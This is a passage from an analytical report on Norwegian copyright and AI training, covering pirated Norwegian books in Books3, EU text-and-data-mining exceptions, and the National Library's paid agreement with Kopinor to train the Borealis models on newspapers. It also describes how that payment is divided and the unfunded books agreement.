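Meanwhile, foreign developers had trained on Norwegian books without asking. In July 2026 researchers at BI Norwegian Business School and OsloMet reported on a search for Scandinavian material in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that several developers have used, including Meta for its Llama models. They found books published in Norway by 27 Norwegian authors, including Jo Nesbø and Vigdis Hjorth, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI*. Margit Sandemo had the most titles, with 21 of the 47 volumes of *Sagaen om Isfolket*, a popular series of historical fantasy novels. Elizabeth Sellevold, whose publishing house manages the series, had not known the books were there and called their inclusion a clear breach of copyright.

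The study gives rights holders a list of names and titles to support what had been a general complaint. Almost everything the researchers found was fiction, so the study especially helps novelists, whose claim rests on the use of their work rather than on Mímir's scores.

But the study has little bearing on whether the National Library has to pay. Both exceptions require lawful access, which a pirated copy does not provide, so Books3 would fall outside them even on the widest reading, whereas the library holds its copies lawfully. Also, 27 authors are a small part of Norwegian literature, so the finding doesn't show that foreign models already contain most of what the library could offer.

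### What a court or legislator would have to decide

A court would first have to decide whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. If it doesn't, the library needs permission for any use its existing research rules don't cover, and Kopinor's position is secure.

If training counts as text and data mining, the library could invoke Article 3 because it is a cultural heritage institution. But it releases its models for general use, not only for researchers, so a court would have to decide whether its purpose still counts as scientific research. The court might also have to decide whether legal deposit gives the library "lawful access" for mining, since Kopinor maintains that the deposit law serves preservation and later research. If the library won on both points, rights holders could not stop the training or demand a fee for it, but they could still object if a released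 model contained or reproduced their texts.

If only Article 4 applies, the outcome depends on whether rightsholders have reserved their rights. Newspapers can do this easily. For older books, someone would have to determine whether an organisation such as Kopinor can reserve rights collectively, including for authors it does not represent. Without that power, a book would be free to use unless its own author had reserved the rights.

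The Storting has limited room to change these rules by itself. A general consent requirement would be hard to reconcile with Article 4, which countries bound by the directive have to implement, and a change to the opt-out would have to come from the EU. The European Commission is planning a further directive to make licensing between rights holders and AI providers easier, according to Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026).

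The Storting can, however, fund payments that copyright law does not require. Norway already pays authors for the use of their books in libraries, although libraries don't need the authors' permission to lend them.

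## What was agreed for newspapers and left unfunded for books

On 19 December 2025 the National Library and Kopinor signed an agreement that lets the library train language models on Norwegian newspapers and give the models away. MBL negotiated the terms, and Kopinor signed on behalf of the members of all 23 of its associations. The front page therefore lists novelists' and composers' organisations, although the agreement concerns only the press.

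### Which texts the library may use

In the preamble, the parties cite Mímir and refer to the library's "collections of protected publications", but the permission is much narrower. It covers only text, not photographs, illustrations, sound or video, and it excludes the specialised press, magazines and weeklies. MBL's members could also exclude whole newspapers or single articles before the agreement began. The library chooses what to train on from what remains.

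The sources differ on how old an article has to be for the agreement to cover it. The English text covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which, read literally, would allow only articles less than a year old. On its website, Kopinor instead describes the agreement as covering newspaper content more than one year old. MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) refers to "historical" content.

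The Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller*, has the same awkward phrase, "opp til ett år fra publiseringstidspunktet". But another clause supports the website's version. The library required the texts left after any withdrawals to be representative in volume, language, genre and period. A collection of only the past year's newspapers could hardly represent any earlier period. The sensible reading is that the library may use only newspapers that are at least a year old.

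The parties also apply it this way. Pernille Børset, head of MBL's legal department, told the trade paper Journalisten that for now the library can train only on content up to and including 2024 (Greger, 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). A one-year delay gives that limit if it is counted from the start of 2026. Counted from the day of the article, it would have allowed content up to November 2025, so the parties seem to count in whole calendar years. Publishers held back the newest content because it is worth the most.

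### What the library may give away

The library may release its trained models free of charge to companies and public bodies, under a licence attached to the agreement, but it may not pass on the training corpus. A company that wants the texts must first get permission from the rights holders, so publishers remain free to sell them. Once a company has permission, the library will help deliver the texts. Newspapers can also ask the library for their own content to build their own services.

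Universities get slightly different terms. They may use the models for internal research without being bound by the licence conditions, but they must release any model, original or modified, under the library's licence.

The main restriction is the ban on specialised models for media and news services. The agreement defines a specialised model as a general model that has been trained further for a particular service. The library may still do any further training a general model needs to work well and avoid bias. A general model can also answer questions about past events.

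Clause 4(d) of the licence does not apply to publishers covered by the agreement unless they have withdrawn their works. The clause is presumably the ban on news services, since Børset says that competing services are allowed when the media supply the content themselves. If so, a newspaper could build a chatbot for its readers on the library's model, but an outside company could not build one to compete with it.

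The library has to enforce these terms. If someone breaks the licence, the library must send a written warning and, if that fails, terminate the licence. Rights holders may also take action themselves, with the library's help. But a downloaded model keeps working after its licence ends, so the library has to find out about the misuse and then rely on the threat of legal action.

In the preamble, the parties write that global technology companies have built generative AI largely on unlawful use of protected works. This fits badly with a clause that allows the library to start from a model such a company has already trained, and the agreement does not deal with how that company got its data. The library can therefore release a model whose Norwegian training data is fully licensed but whose earlier training data is of unknown origin.

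### Withdrawing, and the people Kopinor does not represent

Rights holders can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. They can also list articles for removal because of defamation, privacy, copyright infringement or other reasons. They update the list every three months, and the library must delete the listed articles from its corpus. It does not have to retrain or recall a model already trained on them.

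If a big newspaper group withdrew and the remaining texts were no longer representative, the library could terminate the agreement immediately or ask to renegotiate it, including the price. Either party can do the same if other important assumptions behind the agreement change, but the agreement doesn't list those assumptions. The new mining exceptions could arguably count as such a change if they turned out to make some of the licensed training free.

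The library's right to use texts by people Kopinor does not represent is less settled, because it depends on Kopinor having the Industrial Property Office's approval. Kopinor mentions an extended collective licence when describing the Bookshelf agreement but not the newspaper agreement, and in neither case confirms that it has approval. Without approval, the library can probably still use most staff journalism, but not the many texts newspapers print by people who belong to no association, such as readers' letters, opinion pieces and contributions from local clubs.

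If the extended licence does not cover the agreed use, the library and Kopinor each pay half of any claims from these outsiders. Kopinor pays other claims, provided the library has paid and followed the terms. Under the Bookshelf agreement, the two split the risk only for users abroad, so the library bears more risk in this agreement. That seems reasonable for a use the Copyright Act does not specifically mention.

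### The price

The library pays NOK 45 million for 2026, and the sum then follows the consumer price index. Neither side can give ordinary notice before September 2027, and the earliest exit is 1 January 2028. Newspapers can therefore count on two payments totalling at least NOK 90 million, unless prices fall or the agreement breaks down. After that, the agreement continues one year at a time.

MBL's Børset said that setting a clear price had not been easy because nobody had done this before. MBL will evaluate whether the amount is right. The money comes from a state budget appropriation for this purpose, so the parties negotiated terms with a fixed sum in mind. The sum is almost twice what the library paid for the Bookshelf in 2024.

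In February 2025 Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten and VG, agreed with OpenAI to let ChatGPT answer users with summaries of its newspapers' journalism and links to the articles. This was the closest commercial comparison, but it was of little help because the companies did not publish the price and the deal covered different material. Answering questions about the news requires current articles, and the library gets only old ones. Schibsted can have both deals because the library's licence is not exclusive, and Aftenposten is among the newspapers the library pays.

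### From NOK 45 million to a journalist's bank account

Kopinor included the newspapers' NOK 45 million AI payment in its September 2026 payout, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. The payout totalled NOK 263 million, the largest in Kopinor's history. In November, MBL and the journalists' union began telling individual newspapers how much they would get.

Publishers and writers each get half, or NOK 22.5 million before deductions. MBL and the union set aside separate, undisclosed sums for freelancers and for NTB, the national news agency, whose reports appear in most Norwegian newspapers. The rest goes to the newspapers in the library's corpus. Each newspaper keeps the publisher's half, and its journalists divide the other half equally.

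The library trains only on text, so only journalists who produce text are paid, and photographers and video journalists get nothing. Text journalists are paid whether or not they belong to a union, which is also the rule under an extended licence.

Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the union, said Aftenposten, one of the country's largest newspapers, would get around NOK 450,000, and that a typical payment would be NOK 2,000 to 4,000. He did not specify whether the NOK 450,000 includes the publisher's half. At those rates, it would cover between 112 and 225 people if it is all for the journalists, or between 56 and 112 if it includes the publisher's half. The local parties still had to work out who counts as a writer.

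At some small newspapers the payment is higher, up to almost NOK 10,000. According to Tryggestad, this is because a local paper such as Fjuken gets less money than Aftenposten but has far fewer people to share it. If a newspaper with five writers had NOK 40,000 to divide, each would get NOK 8,000. At Aftenposten, NOK 450,000 shared among 150 writers would be NOK 3,000 each.

This works only if a newspaper's share is not proportional to the size of its staff. The organisations gave Journalisten the names of the newspapers but not the amounts, so outsiders cannot check the formula. The library has agreed to give Kopinor information about the corpus's contents to use in distributing the money, so the formula may depend partly on how much text each newspaper has in the corpus, and a local newspaper with three journalists can have a very long archive.

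Equal shares are a crude way to pay for past work. As Greger describes the scheme, the money goes to the editorial staff, while the texts date from 2024 or earlier, so someone hired last year could receive as much as a colleague who has written for the paper since the 1990s. Tryggestad defends the simplicity because calculating individual shares would take dedicated staff. The union did not think it sensible to spend millions of the pot on that, which seems reasonable when a typical payment is a few thousand kroner.

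The money was not the main point for the union either. Tryggestad called it historic that the government and the library recognised the value of journalists' work. Geir Engen of MBL largely agreed and added that whether a model understands Norwegian conditions depends on the quality of its training material. Both had reasons to want an agreement at almost any price, so the NOK 45 million is a poor guide to what newspaper text is worth.

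### The Borealis models

The library launched the first models trained under the agreement, the Borealis series, on 10 August 2026. They handle Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian. The government has also asked the library for models in the Sámi languages. By November the library had made a second version, according to Børset.

The launch drew a full house at the library in Oslo. Aas and Larsen (2026), in *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene*, reported that culture minister Lubna Jaffery called it a red-letter day. The AI expert Morten Goodwin thought the models could make a difference. Urke (2026), in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser*, described work on the project as a lot of banging one's head against the wall.

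The library used protected newspaper text in both basic training and later fine-tuning, which Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* presents as a first. Mímir's researchers had already trained models on newspapers in 2024, so the new elements are the fine-tuning and a licence that allows general use. MBL emphasises the licence, and in *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) it credits Norway with a leading role in making models trained on licensed material freely available.

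Digi.no reports that the newspapers were meant to improve Borealis's performance in modern Norwegian, but it gives no test results. Showing a benefit would require comparing Borealis with an otherwise identical model trained without newspapers, as Mímir did. The library is well placed to run this comparison, and the result would help both sides before they discuss the price for 2028. For now, the measured evidence that newspaper text is beneficial comes from Mímir's much older models.

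### The books agreement

Books were supposed to come next. Kopinor wrote on 14 October 2026 that it and the library had finished negotiating an agreement on books, but that it could not take effect without funding. The government's budget proposal for 2027, presented a week earlier, included the second year of funding for newspapers but none for books.

The heads of Kopinor, the Norwegian Publishers' Association and NFFO responded with an article addressed to Jaffery by first name. They complained mainly that the government was abandoning its own project halfway. It had commissioned the research, paid for the newspapers and promised in its political programme to develop Norwegian language models further. A year earlier, Jaffery had called the work important and said that the government was speeding up, but the three wrote that it was apparently not so important this year.

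They also argued that rights holders' organisations around the world were watching. They described the newspaper agreement as the first publicly funded one to pay rights holders while allowing open models trained on their work, and said other countries had been waiting for Norway's next step. They wrote that without the full range of Norwegian literature and knowledge, the country would be building infrastructure that did not deliver well enough.

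The complaint about consistency is strong. The government asked about books and newspapers together in 2023, and its stated aims for Norwegian language and culture give no reason to stop at newspapers. The claim about quality is weaker, because Mímir measured little or no benefit from books once a model had been trained on the newspapers. An official looking for savings could cite that result, but only by ignoring how poorly the tests suited books.

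According to *Og likevel* (Amundsen, 2026), Jaffery said when presenting the tight budget on 7 October that the government had to give priority to defence and sound economic management, with Europe heading into a fifth winter of war. The culture ministry would still get NOK 28.1 billion. Her explanation was general, came a week before the article about books, and does not address it. The ministry's budget could have included another NOK 45 million, less than 0.2 percent of the total, so the omission was a matter of priorities.

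A simpler reason why newspapers kept their money and books got none is that the library must pay for newspapers through 2027, whatever the government thinks of the results. It owes nothing under the books agreement, which has not taken effect. Newspaper rights holders, who negotiated first, got two years of protection from this kind of budget. The October proposal gave authors and book publishers no such commitment, though the Storting has the final say on the budget.

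The three organisations did not state in the article what the books would cost, but the newspaper price allows a rough guess. Mímir used 9 billion words of in-copyright newspapers. If the library now trains on a similar amount, it pays half an øre per word each year. At that rate, the 18 billion words of in-copyright books in Mímir would cost NOK 90 million a year. The real figure could be quite different, since the parties had no reason to price books by the word.

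In October, the government proposed NOK 6 million more for the scheme that buys new books for public libraries (Isaksen and Haga, 2026, *Seks millioner kroner til innkjøpsordningen*). NFFO had asked for an increase of NOK 47.4 million, and it was not yet clear whether any of the NOK 6 million would go to non-fiction.
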